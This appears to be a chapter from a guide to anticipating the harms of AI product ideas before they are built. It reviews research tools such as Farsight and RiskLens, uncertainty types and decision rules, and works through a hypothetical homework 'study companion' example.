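The questions about leaving a product unbuilt are the most useful addition for a product team. About 43% of participants thought people would develop more without AI for their chosen task, for instance by depending less on technology or learning skills themselves. But 33% thought its absence would limit human potential, often by wasting time. Two participants disagreed about AI for buying groceries, although both expected people to lose some help without it. One valued having to go out and meet people, and opposed the idea. The other saw less reliance on AI as a benefit, but still supported the idea.

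In the end, 83% of participants wanted someone to develop their chosen use. The harms and benefits they saw in not developing it predicted this decision better than those they saw in developing it. This does not show that the extra questions changed anyone's mind, because some participants may have found reasons for a view they already held. Among those who opposed their chosen use, 55% also thought the current type of AI should not exist at all, compared with 14% of all participants. Participants were also judging ideas they had thought of themselves, so the 83% does not measure support for AI products in general.

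The team could ask what pupils would do if nobody built the study companion. A pupil with two graduate parents would ask them for help. One whose parents work nights might copy a friend's answers or use a general chatbot with no hint rule. A harm analysis that compares the companion with a patient human tutor would therefore overstate its harm to some pupils.

### Can speculation do harm?

In 2007, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to how ethicists were writing about nanotechnology. He argued that speculative ethics "foreshortens the conditional". A writer begins with what would follow if some technology became possible but soon drops the "if", and readers debate a mere possibility as though it were on its way. In his view, this takes time and attention from problems that people already have. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) describes his argument and the replies to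 it.

The study companion's team could easily make this mistake. Someone might say that if the companion could detect depression from the way a pupil types, the company would have to decide whom to tell. The team might then spend an hour arguing about parents, counsellors and consent without asking whether typing reveals depression. They might also fail to discuss the shared family laptop, which already exists and may let a pupil's brother read everything.

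Several philosophers have replied to Nordmann. Rebecca Roache argued in 2008 that ethical debate should not be confined to current technology. Armin Grunwald and Cynthia Selin argue that imagined futures can help people examine their assumptions even if those futures never come true. Nordmann himself, writing with Arie Rip in 2009, accepted that ethics needs some controlled speculation. Another reply, which de Jong takes from the philosopher Huw Price, is that a very large harm may deserve attention even if it is unlikely.

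These replies show that Nordmann's objection does not rule out scenarios altogether, but they do less to answer his worry about attention. An hour spent on an unlikely future cannot be spent on anything else, even if it teaches the team something about its assumptions. Price's point can make this problem worse, because if a harm only has to be large enough to deserve attention, people with vivid imaginations can always find one that outranks the family laptop.

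de Jong proposes to match the type of ethical analysis to the maturity of the technology. Outcomes-oriented ethics assesses what a technology may do. Meaning-oriented ethics examines how people currently imagine and describe it, which values and assumptions lie behind their promises, and who has the power to shape them. For maturity, de Jong uses the nine technology readiness levels that NASA devised. At levels 1 to 3, when researchers are still establishing whether something can work, she recommends meaning-oriented ethics. At levels 4 to 6, as prototypes appear, outcomes-oriented methods join it, and at levels 7 to 9 they become the main approach.

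Her example is quantum technology. She puts quantum computing and communication at the lowest levels and quantum sensing considerably higher, yet ethicists have written mostly about the outcomes of the first two and somewhat neglected sensing. She says there may be an exception for severe and well-supported dangers, such as a future quantum computer that could break widely used encryption.

This is a sensible answer to Nordmann because it directs speculation to where some evidence can constrain it. But it is awkward to apply to an AI product idea. The study companion does not exist, which suggests a low level, but the language model inside it is already widely used, which suggests a high one. The team would have to set the level separately for each effect, high for wrong explanations and low for several years of stored conversations.

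Meaning-oriented questions are also useful here, and they don't require the team to predict anything. For example, the team could ask why it calls the product a "companion". The word implies friendship to a teenager, but the school is paying for homework help.

### Which uncertainty can a team reduce?

Uncertainty about the future covers several different problems. Nanayakkara and colleagues separate three by comparing a scenario with a statistical model. A scenario writer chooses which factors to include, estimates how each behaves, and uses them to generate possible futures. The researchers illustrate this with earlier work on deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) in elections, where the factors included who might make a deepfake, why, and how it would spread.

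Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge about these factors. Someone who wrongly believes that true stories spread faster online than false ones will write misleading scenarios about deepfakes. Better information reduces this uncertainty. For example, people who have run for office could describe the harassment they faced. In Leila's story, the team does not know whether chatbots remove the mistakes from homework, but it can find out from teachers.

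Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about which factors to include. A scenario that leaves out social media cannot show a deepfake spreading there, however accurate the rest is. Leila's story contains no younger children, so it cannot show what happens when a ten-year-old borrows her account. People from other disciplines and backgrounds can suggest missing factors, but the team can never be sure it has them all. The same uncertainty affects what counts as a harm, since people may disagree about which definition of fairness applies.

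Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance and the variability of human behaviour, and no research beforehand can remove it. For example, luck partly determines whether a particular deepfake goes viral, and whether the first pupil to find a serious fault in the companion tells a teacher or posts it online to a large audience.

The distinction helps a team decide what to do next. The team can investigate an epistemic gap and invite different people to look for an ontological one, but it can only prepare for chance, such as by deciding who would answer a complaint on a Sunday night. Nanayakkara and colleagues also warn that researchers have incentives to expect good results from their own work. They want researchers to explain how they arrived at their scenarios, including how they chose the factors. A company that hopes to sell the study companion has an even stronger incentive, so its team should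 record which links in each story it has checked and who decided which ones to leave out.

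## Can language models and incident records reveal harms a team would miss?

A team that writes its own scenarios can use only what its members know or can imagine. Researchers have built tools that add two outside sources. In one approach, a language model lists possible uses of a product idea and the people each use would affect, then suggests how those people might be harmed. In the other, a program searches records of past incidents for the ones most similar to the idea.

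A language model can describe harms that have never happened, but it can also describe impossible ones. An incident search returns only recorded events, so it cannot find the first harm of its kind, and its results reflect any bias in what people report.

AHA!, which Zana Buçinca and colleagues presented in 2023, takes a description of an AI system and a set of ways it might misbehave, then uses a language model and crowdworkers to produce examples of harm to particular stakeholders. ExploreGen, by Viviane Herdel and colleagues, generates possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act. BLIP, by Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues, extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, then summarises and groups them for researchers to browse.

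### Farsight

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) combined language models with incident records in *Farsight* and ran the most careful early test of the two together. Farsight works inside the software where people write prompts for a language model, because a prompt is often the first version of an AI product. In a preliminary study of ten prompt writers, the six without expertise in responsible AI did not usually think about harms while writing prompts.

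Farsight converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this embedding with those of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A symbol above the prompt shows how many reports are moderately or remotely similar.

The symbol measures how closely a prompt resembles past incident reports, although it looks like a danger warning. The researchers set its two thresholds so that about 30% of 1,000 real prompts would have at least one moderately similar report. A red number therefore means a prompt is closer to past incidents than most prompts are. A new kind of dangerous product might not get a red number.

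Clicking the symbol opens a list of similar incidents and possible uses, and another click opens a tree of harms. By default, the language model suggests six uses: two that the maker intends, two in high-stakes fields such as medicine or law, and two kinds of misuse. For each use, it then lists three direct and two indirect stakeholders and one harm to each stakeholder, 30 harms in all. The user can edit, delete or add to any of them.

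For the study companion, the model might suggest that an older pupil could log in to a younger one's account. The younger pupil and the friend whose secret she typed in are then both stakeholders. Other suggestions might be absurd. When participants in the main study tried Farsight on a maths tutor, it sometimes suggested that scammers would use the tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants thought this was relevant, while others dismissed it as unrealistic.

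Participants also disagreed about a more ordinary suggestion, that students without the maths tutor might feel left behind. Some considered this an important harm. Others said that a product cannot harm people who do not use it. That view would also rule out the harm to Omar in the scenario about Leila's class.

### What people could do afterwards

The main study had 42 participants, all at Google and half of them software engineers. They first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms of an email summariser, without help. The researchers then randomly assigned 14 participants to each of three tools and had them use it to examine a program that detects toxic text. Finally, everyone listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

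One group used the full version of Farsight and another used Farsight Lite, which has the alerts and suggestions but no editable tree. The third group used a written guide that combined Microsoft's harm-modelling exercise with the classification by Shelby and colleagues.

| Tool | Change in number of harms listed without help | Change in rated likelihood and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight, full version | +2.42 | Not significant |
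| Farsight Lite | +3.00 | Not significant |
| Written guide | −0.14 | Not significant |

These are large gains for one short session, and chance is unlikely to explain either. They are also more informative than the number of harms people listed while using the tools. Participants listed about four more harms with Farsight than with the guide, but the language model had written many of them and participants only had to select the ones they agreed with.

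The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero, which is weaker than testing whether one group improved more than another. They suggest that the guide may have tired three people who did worse after using it. Participants also did the last task immediately afterward, so the study does not show whether the improvement would last until their next project.

At first, most participants started from a failure of the software, such as a wrong summary, but afterwards more of them started from a person using it in a particular situation. The full version had the strongest effect on whether people considered indirect stakeholders and cascading harms, which include harms that follow from other harms and those that occur even when the software works properly. For example, after seeing the suggestion that a biased toxicity detector might unfairly reject job applicants, one participant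 added that it could also undermine the company's efforts to hire a more diverse staff.

The study used PaLM 2, a Google model that much stronger ones have since replaced. Newer models would probably suggest fewer absurd harms, but they would not necessarily help people agree on which harms matter.

### Raters who barely agree

A longer list of harms is no better if the additions are trivial or impossible, so Wang and colleagues asked seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom had co-written the paper, to rate the harms. Participants had listed 989 harms, 895 of them distinct. Three raters scored each one for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale, without knowing which tool the participant had used.

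The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 60 of 100 harms severe and the rest mild. If their ratings were unrelated, they would still agree on about 52 harms, calling 36 severe and 16 mild. If they actually agree on 57, kappa is (0.57 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

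Because the ratings were on a four-point scale, the researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 as worse than one between 1 and 2. The average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The researchers weighted disagreements by the square of the difference between ratings, so a kappa of 0.09 means that the total squared disagreement was only 9% smaller than chance would produce. For example, three raters scored the risk that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood, and 1, 3 and 4 for severity.

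Wang and colleagues conclude that participants listed more harms while the quality stayed the same. The ratings are too noisy to show that the quality stayed the same. The additional harms could have been somewhat milder or more serious than the earlier ones, and the raters might not have detected the difference.

The disagreement also matters to a team that scores its own list. The researchers think it partly reflects the raters' different backgrounds and knowledge, in which case training them to agree could discard useful information. Suppose an engineer and a school counsellor rate the severity of a pupil confiding in the study companion instead of an adult. The engineer gives it 1 and the counsellor gives it 4. The average of 2.5 represents neither view, and the team would learn more by asking the counsellor what she has seen.

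### How RiskLens compares a product with past incidents

Farsight's users rated its incident list lower than its other features. Some thought reports of chatbots inventing facts were too general to help with a maths tutor. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) address this problem by asking which past incidents offer useful evidence about a new product. Their system contains 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public repository of AI incidents and controversies, and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new products.

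GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describes every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology and the people who use it. RiskLens then gives each pair of product and incident a relevance score:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + 0.503*s* + *b*)

Each *m* is 1 if the product and incident have the same value for a feature and 0 otherwise, and each β is that feature's weight. The term *s* is the similarity between the two written descriptions, and *b* is a constant. The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

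The table compares the study companion with two invented incidents. In incident A, a companionship chatbot encourages a distressed adult to hurt himself. In incident B, marking software gives unfairly low grades to pupils at poor schools. The weights come from RiskLens, but the matches and text similarities are invented. The constant, −3, is also invented because the researchers do not report theirs.

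| Feature | Weight | Incident A matches | Incident B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | Yes | No |
| Application domain | 1.058 | No | Yes |
| Scale of operation | 0.940 | No | Yes |
| Deployment setting | 0.859 | Yes | No |
| Output type | 0.762 | Yes | No |
| Target user group | 0.650 | No | Yes |
| Model class | 0.632 | Yes | No |
| Interaction modality | 0.489 | Yes | No |
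| Total weight of matches | | 3.920 | 2.648 |
| Text similarity × 0.503 | | 0.40 × 0.503 = 0.201 | 0.60 × 0.503 = 0.302 |
| Total after subtracting 3 | | 1.121 | −0.050 |
| **Score** | | **0.75** | **0.49** |

Incident A ranks higher even though incident B happened in schools and has a more similar description. A different constant would change both scores but not their order. This ranking is useful to the study companion's team, which might otherwise search only for failures of educational software.

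The formula counts shared features whether or not they caused the harm. For example, both products may run on phones, but that may have nothing to do with why the chatbot encouraged self-harm. The formula also doesn't account for cases where one important difference, such as a safeguard, makes an incident irrelevant. A person has to read the incident and decide whether the same thing could happen again.

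### GPT-4o as trainer and judge

To find the weights, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents on six scales, including contextual relevance and factual accuracy. They averaged the ratings and adjusted the weights until RiskLens predicted the averages as closely as possible.

They then compared RiskLens with a generic baseline that used only the similarity of the descriptions. For 50 products outside the training data, they paired the two systems' top five recommendations and left out identical pairs. GPT-4o chose the incident from RiskLens in 212 of 246 pairs (86.2%). For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the baseline found one in which Amazon's Alexa suggested a dangerous physical challenge.

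The phishing case is clearly more useful. But the 86.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o both supplied the training labels and judged the comparison. Unlike the baseline, RiskLens was trained to predict GPT-4o's relevance labels, so GPT-4o's judgments were always likely to favour it.

As a human check, one of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and another verified the answers. Their answers matched GPT-4o's on 86% of the pairs (kappa 0.71). This suggests that the preference is not peculiar to GPT-4o, but both researchers had helped build the system, and the second did not judge the pairs independently. The kappa is much higher than in the Farsight study, probably in part because choosing the more relevant of two incidents is easier than rating how severe a possible harm would be.

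A further test used 150 products from the 20 months after the training period ended in October 2024. GPT-4o chose the top incident from RiskLens for 128 of them (85.3%). The market had changed by then, with autonomous agents rising from 1% of the earlier products to 18% of the later ones. The weights therefore seem to work for newer products, at least by GPT-4o's standard of relevance.

### What RiskLens users found missing

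Another study tested RiskLens on 21 people familiar with AI, including graduate students and researchers. Each chose or invented a product, drew a diagram of how they would assess its risks, used RiskLens and then revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness, rigour and confidence. One participant began with "a gut feeling" and later used the incident reports to justify a rating.

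The study had no control group, and nobody other than the participants rated the plans. People who had spent up to two hours on the subject might have felt better about a second attempt even without RiskLens. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of how people experienced the tool than of whether they made better plans.

The participants' complaints were more informative. They wanted RiskLens to account for a country's laws, vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and how a harm spreads. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent might not apply to a company that already obtains it. In response, Tang and colleagues added 13 features and retrained the system, after which GPT-4o chose its recommendations in 91.4% of pairs. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 86.2%, because the researchers had also rewritten the judging criteria using the same participants'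 comments.

At the ideation stage, GPT-4o has to guess the failure mechanism, one of the new features, because the study companion has not failed yet. If it guesses a data leak, RiskLens will favour incidents involving leaks, and the team may see less about pupils becoming dependent on the companion. The team should therefore run the search several times with different guesses.

### From a harm to something a team can change

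Several Farsight participants complained that the tool showed them harms without suggesting how to address them, and one said it added to their anxiety. Other researchers have tried to connect harms to choices that a team can still change, such as which model to use or which data to collect.

*RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the model. The paper notes that Farsight and AHA! would give the same warnings about two image generators even if only one had been trained on pornography. Developers are supposed to describe such differences in model cards. But only 14% of the roughly 461,000 cards collected from the website Hugging Face had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were copies.

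RiskRAG draws on 649 incidents and 2,672 model cards with distinct risk sections. It finds the models and incidents most similar to the model a team is considering, then uses GPT-4o to turn their risks into a report with suggested remedies. In a test with 50 developers, 74% preferred this report to an ordinary model card for the task they had to do. The study companion's team could use such a report to choose between two language models before building anything.

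RiskRAG ranks risks higher when they apply to more of the example uses and when they have already caused recorded harm. A rare but fatal failure in one use could therefore appear below a minor fault that affects four.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, start from five types of bias and ask which harms people expect from each:

- **Representation bias:** the data leave out part of the population.
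- **Measurement bias:** the system uses a poor stand-in for what it is meant to measure.
- **Algorithmic bias:** choices in the model's design cause more errors for some groups.
- **Evaluation bias:** the developers test the system on unsuitable data or with the wrong measure.
- **Deployment bias:** people use the system in a way or place its designers did not intend.

The researchers wrote 40 short scenarios about disease diagnosis and hiring, covering every combination of five biases and four stakeholders in each field. After an introductory lecture, 251 students read two scenarios each and chose up to two harms from a list. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'. The results form an ethical matrix, a table with stakeholders in the rows, biases in the columns and the harms chosen most often in the cells. 80% chose diminished health and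 well-being for a patient facing algorithmic bias, and 72% chose lost opportunity for a job applicant facing evaluation bias.

A school using the study companion's stored conversations to decide who gets extra tuition would be an example of deployment bias. If pupils and teachers expect this to deny some children a place, the team can forbid the practice in its contracts, which is more practical than a general warning about unfairness.

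ECHO's evidence is tentative. The choice of harm clearly varied with the type of bias for only one of the eight stakeholders, marginalised patients. Four other results passed only a lenient statistical threshold. The matrix records what students thought would happen, and some chose violence as a harm in scenarios that contained none. ECHO also leaves out harms to society because they are hard to trace to one decision. A team that used only this matrix would miss the loss of human tutors across thousands of schools.

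### Does a generated list replace the team's own thinking?

When a tool lists 30 harms in a few seconds, a team may be tempted to approve the list and move on. Zhao and colleagues had the same worry when they chose stories over automatic lists. Wang and colleagues describe a tension between making a tool easy to use and making people stop to reflect. They tried to encourage reflection by making the tree editable and putting questions such as "increased labor?" in its empty boxes.

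The Farsight paper argues that the full version of the tool, which takes more effort to use, was more effective than Farsight Lite on every measure. The paper's figures contradict this, because people who had used Lite identified an average of 3.00 more harms in the final task than before, compared with 2.42 for those who had used the full version. The full version did more to make people consider indirect stakeholders and cascading harms, so the extra effort may improve how people think about harms without helping them identify more.

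Participants improved in the final task, when they no longer had the tool, which suggests it hadn't just done their thinking for them. This offers some reassurance about over-reliance. But they knew the study was about harms, and they used the tool only briefly. A team that uses one for every product idea over a year may behave differently, and it has no reason to practise without the tool.

Relying too heavily on generated lists would do more damage if they consistently missed the same harms. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, looked for such gaps using 91,930 news articles about AI from 266 websites in 30 countries. Models further trained on the news coverage identified some categories of harm that two instruction-tuned models, GPT-4 and a smaller one, missed. The researchers asked GPT-4 for only one negative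 impact at a time, which probably favoured obvious answers, and newer models may have different gaps. Still, teams that all consult the same model are likely to overlook the same harms.

Even a mediocre generated list might be an improvement for the six people who never thought about harms while writing prompts. A sensible compromise is for each member of the study companion's team to write a list alone before anyone opens the tool, because nobody can write an independent list after reading the model's suggestions. They can then compare their lists with the generated one and write down why they keep or reject each new harm.

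### Testing whether the warnings come true

These studies measured how many harms people listed, how varied the harms were, and how relevant, likely or severe they seemed. None of the researchers checked whether the harms later occurred.

Tang and colleagues already have much of the data for a better test. They could take products from 2023, give RiskLens only the incidents recorded by then, and save its warnings. They could then search later records for harms involving those products and compare the results with warnings that people had written without the tool.

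The language model would also have to predate the harms, because otherwise it might just repeat reports of them from its training data. Many products never attract a reporter's attention, so a warning could be right even if no incident was recorded. The researchers would also need to count false alarms. A tool that suggests 30 harms for every product idea will sometimes be right by luck, and the team will have to spend time on the other suggestions.

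## How does a team choose which ideas to build, change or drop?

A team that has finished its interviews, scenarios and searches may have ten product ideas and a list of possible harms for each. Jung and colleagues noticed that research on early AI design had focused on generating ideas and offered little help with choosing between them, so they designed a selection process for companies and tried it with professionals who make AI products.

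The impact-effort matrix is a common business tool that sorts projects by how much they would achieve and how much work they need. Its users generally assume that they can build the product. The researchers kept impact but replaced effort with risk, so that a team could also ask whether the product would work and whom it might hurt.

### A card, fifteen questions and a matrix

Before the meeting, somebody fills in a one-page card for each idea. It has a title, a short description and four roles: who pays, who uses the product, who runs the service, and who else it affects. The card also states what the system does, what it must infer to do that, and what data it needs. For the study companion, the school pays, pupils use it, the company runs it, and the others affected include classmates and tutors. The companion gives hints, so it must use a pupil's messages and homework to infer what she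 has misunderstood.

Each member of the team then rates the idea alone, answering high, medium or low to 15 questions.

| Heading | What the questions cover |
|---|---|
| Would people want it? | Value to users; value to the payer; revenue; other value to the service; how many people would use it and how often; chance of harm to users or other stakeholders |
| Can we build it? | Quality of the data; how well the model must perform to be worth its risks; harmful bias; how often it would make errors; how serious they would be; misuse |
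| Can we afford it? | Cost to build; cost to run; indirect harm to society |

Harm appears under all three headings because the researchers wanted ethics to be part of an ordinary business discussion. This placement makes ethics harder to skip, but harm to society fits oddly under "Can we afford it?" because the company may never have to pay for that harm.

Finally, each person rates the idea as a "keeper", a "maybe" or a "showstopper". A facilitator displays everyone's ratings side by side and steers the discussion towards the largest disagreements. The team then places the idea on a matrix of risk and benefit. It goes ahead with ideas that have high benefit and low risk, ranks last or drops those with low benefit and high risk, and discusses the rest further.

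### Six ideas, four teams

Jung and colleagues tested the process with 15 professionals, including designers, data scientists, engineers and product managers, in four teams. All had at least two years' experience of AI product work, and the recruitment messages had not mentioned ethics. In a 90-minute online workshop, each team played the staff of a fictional education company and judged six ideas. Participants had 15 minutes to rate three ideas alone, which allowed about 20 seconds per question, and then ten minutes to place them as a team. They then repeated both steps with the other three ideas.

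All four teams rated two ideas as high-risk and low-benefit. One was a system for evaluating teachers from classroom cameras, test results and student ratings. The other was an exam proctor that would watch pupils' faces, eyes and posture for signs of cheating. The teams generally saw low risk and high benefit in a career adviser and in a programming assistant that explains concepts without giving away the code. Some teams also rated essay marking or a story generator as low-risk and high-benefit.

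The teacher evaluation system might have helped school administrators, but participants gave more weight to the teachers, who would neither use nor pay for it. They doubted that anyone could reliably label nervous behaviour for the exam proctor, since such behaviour varies between cultures. They also thought a false accusation could badly damage a pupil's relationship with the school.

The teams agreed quickly about risks but took longer to agree about benefits, because participants kept asking, "but benefits for whom?" The programming assistant might save a university money, but student tutors would lose income and a chance to learn by teaching. Essay marking would help teachers, but their schools would pay for it. Some participants also thought the programming assistant added little for students who already had ChatGPT. Risks may have been easier to agree on because a single serious harm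 can be enough to call an idea risky, while judging its benefit means comparing gains to several groups.

Participants also changed ideas without being asked. One suggested selling the essay marker for exam preparation, and another wanted to replace the scores with example essays that teachers could use for comparison. Almost all their changes were to the business side, such as who would buy the product.

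The agreement between teams is encouraging, but it does not show that they can foresee new harms. The researchers supplied all six ideas and drew the risky ones from an incident database, so others had already discovered the problems with similar products. The teacher evaluation card even said that the system would help schools lay off underperforming staff. The best sign of foresight is that participants thought of the student tutors when they considered the programming assistant, although its card listed no affected outsiders.

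No team judged the ideas without the cards and matrix, so the process may have added little to the participants' good sense. The participants had no stake in the ideas, whereas a team might judge its own director's idea much less critically. They also had little expertise in education, and most said they did not normally help to choose new products.

Even so, the card seems worth copying. Participants liked it more than the researchers had expected, and some wanted it for their own companies. Participants also noticed that the rating sheet had no question about regulation, such as data protection law, which is a serious omission for a product that stores teenagers' messages.

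### Why judge several ideas together?

People are more critical of a design when they can see alternatives. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues showed this in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right* (2006) with three paper mock-ups of a heating control. They randomly assigned 48 students and recent graduates to four groups of 12. Three groups tried one design each, and the fourth tried all three.

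| Design | Rating when seen alone (out of 10) | Rating when seen with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Dials | 9.08 | 8.13 |
| Drop-down lists | 8.83 | 8.39 |
| Timelines | 7.92 | 6.89 |

The fall was statistically significant for the dials and timelines and narrowly missed significance for the lists. The researchers also analysed the comments of half the participants. Praise fell for all three designs. Criticism rose significantly only for the timelines, the weakest design, from an average of 1.9 negative comments to 5.1. None of the 36 people who saw a single design rejected it, while three of the 12 who saw all three designs rejected one.

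Politeness is one likely explanation. Someone who sees a single design may assume that its makers are committed to it and not want to disappoint them. When there are three designs, the decision seems open, and a person can criticise one while praising another. Comparison also makes faults easier to notice. A pupil who has only seen a study companion that remembers everything may not realise that it could work without doing so.

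Dow et al. (2010) argue that repeatedly improving one design can keep designers from noticing alternatives, while working on several in parallel may reveal constraints and opportunities they had not seen.

The heating study measured opinions about usability, so it is only indirect evidence about harm. Seeing more designs also did not lead to more substantial suggestions for improvement. When a team compares three bad ideas, the least harmful one may look good beside the other two. The team can guard against this by adding the option of building nothing.

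### When the ranking depends on the rule

A team that plots ideas on a matrix of benefit and risk still has to decide how much benefit would justify a given harm. Suppose two ideas would each affect 90 users and 10 outsiders, and the team scores the effect on each person, with positive numbers for people who end up better off.

| | 90 users | 10 outsiders | Average | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
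| Idea A | +3 each | −8 each | 1.9 | −8 |
| Idea B | +1.5 each | 0 each | 1.35 | 0 |

Idea A's average is (90 × 3 − 10 × 8) / 100 = 1.9. A team that maximises the average would choose A, and a team that protects the worst-off would choose B. More research into the effects would not resolve this, because both teams accept the same numbers but disagree about whether modest gains for many people can make up for a serious loss to a few who gain nothing.

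Averaging gives everyone's gains and losses equal weight, but it allows 90 people's convenience to outweigh 10 people's injuries. Protecting the worst-off prevents that but ignores how much everybody else gains. Under that rule, the team would still choose idea B if A gave each user +300, and it would build nothing if B left each outsider even 0.1 worse off.

A team can compromise by counting harms more heavily than benefits. Idea A falls behind B once a point of harm counts for more than about 1.7 points of benefit. That is a modest weight for harm to people who never agreed to the product, so A's lead is not very secure.

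It also depends on whether the team has identified everyone affected. With 17 outsiders instead of 10, A's total would be 270 − 136 = 134, just below B's 135. A team that overlooked seven of them would choose A even though its own rule favors B. The scores are uncertain too, because the experienced raters in the Farsight study agreed little about severity.

**A veto** rules out any idea that crosses a fixed limit. If the limit is a loss of 5 points to any person, the team rejects A, however many users it would please. Unlike the worst-off rule, a veto tolerates smaller losses. If each outsider lost 4 points, A would pass and then win on its average of 2.3. The "showstopper" on the rating sheet is weaker than a veto because the whole team still discusses the idea and decides. *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, suggests "no-go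 criteria" as one way for a public agency to decide when to reject a system. As with value dams, the team should set the limit beforehand and give a reason for it.

**Uncertainty** complicates all these rules. Suppose A might do no harm at all, but if it did, each outsider would lose 20 points.

| | Average if the harm does not occur | Average if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Idea A | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Idea B | 1.35 | 1.35 |

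If the probability of harm is *p*, A's expected average is 2.7 − 2*p*, which is higher than B's when *p* is below 67.5%. The team doesn't need an exact probability to apply this rule. If it has good reason to think that *p* is between 10% and 30%, A has the higher expected average throughout that range.

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend even a range of probabilities. A team might be in this position when it asks whether several years with a study companion would make teenagers less willing to confide in people. It could choose the idea with the better worst case, which is B (1.35 against 0.7 for A). Or it could minimise regret, the gap between the result it gets and the best it could have had. The largest possible regret is 0.65 for A, if the harm occurs, and 1.35 for B, if it does not, so this rule favours A. Neither rule needs probabilities, but because they disagree here, the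 team still has to decide which mistake it would rather make.

**A precautionary rule** requires the team to show that a product is safe enough before it proceeds if a serious or irreversible harm is plausible, even if nobody can say how likely the harm is. This would stop A for now. "Plausible" is hard to apply because someone can imagine a disaster for any product. Before calling a harm plausible, a team could require either a recorded incident of the same kind or a mechanism that it can test. Refusing to build can also leave people worse off, so the team could run a small trial that is easy to stop, provided that the trial itself cannot cause the irreversible harm.

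### Should anyone build it?

Many toolkits assume that somebody has already decided to build the system. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) was written to get US public agencies to question that decision. One of its examples is a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud that wrongly flagged more than 90% of its cases. The agency used the system for over two years before discovering this.

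The researchers developed the guidebook over eight months with 32 people: agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates. Its 132 questions cover goals and intended use (52), society and law (38), data and modelling (18), and the organisation's ability to govern the system (24). One question is what problems the tool might create elsewhere if it worked perfectly. For example, a developer whose managers had asked for a model to find unsuspected fraud realised that it would produce more referrals than staff could investigate.

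An agency would use the guidebook in four stages:

1. A facilitator picks the topics and invites the people who should discuss them.
2. The group selects questions and discusses them, while the facilitator records disagreements and missing information.
3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any further work, and the main counter-arguments with a reply to each.
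4. The agency publishes the report, invites comments and explains what it will do about them.

The researchers originally required everyone to agree on the recommendation, but participants thought this was impractical. Recording the counter-arguments seems better, because a forced consensus could hide a frontline worker's objection.

The evidence for the *Situate AI Guidebook* comes from the people who helped design it, who said what they needed and commented on drafts. The agencies planned to pilot it afterwards. No pilot results appear to have been published, and the guidebook's page lists the first version as a work in progress. The guidebook may well improve decisions, but nobody has yet shown that an agency used it to reject or change a system.

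Srinivasan and Laird want agencies to begin with a problem and compare possible solutions, including some without technology. An agency would assess any AI option on the evidence that it works, the quality of its data, the agency's readiness and the results of a risk assessment. Virginia already requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several options before using it. The Data Integration Support Center's *AI Use Case Development Checklist* (2026) is less strict. It covers 11 dimensions, but its makers describe it as a reference, not a pass/fail test.

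Teams seem to rarely make formal decisions about which ideas to build, change or drop. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied 91 abandoned AI systems from a public incident repository. Organisations had dropped 85% of them after deployment and only 5% at the proposal stage. The repository mostly covers systems already in use, so it will miss many ideas that were dropped early. Chappidi and Singh therefore also surveyed 28 practitioners, few of whom reported a formal process for deciding whether to build.

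The survey collected 17 systems that organisations had abandoned or that practitioners thought they should have abandoned. Development problems contributed in 14 cases and ethical concerns in only three. Chappidi and Singh suggest using costs to discourage projects that also carry ethical risks. That could work when a harm would lead to lawsuits or lost customers. It would do little to protect classmates whose secrets pupils type into the study companion, because that harm may never cost the company anything.

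### Three versions of the study companion

The team could compare three versions that differ only in what information they keep. The scores below are invented. They cover 80 pupils who use the companion and 20 classmates whom those pupils mention but who do not use it.

| Version | What it keeps | Each pupil | Each classmate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory | Every conversation | +4 | −4 | 2.4 |
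| Topic record | A list of school topics the pupil found difficult | +2.5 | −0.5 | 1.9 |
| No memory | Nothing after the conversation ends | +1.5 | 0 | 1.2 |

A team that chooses the option with the best average would build full memory, while a team that protects the worst-off group would choose no memory. If the team rules out any option with a loss greater than 2, it drops full memory, and the topic record then has the best average.

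Scoring people only as groups can miss some of those who matter most. A pupil whose violent father finds her stored messages could lose far more than any classmate. Another pupil might write about self-harm on several nights, and only the version with full memory could connect those conversations. The team should therefore score these two pupils separately before it decides who would be worst off.

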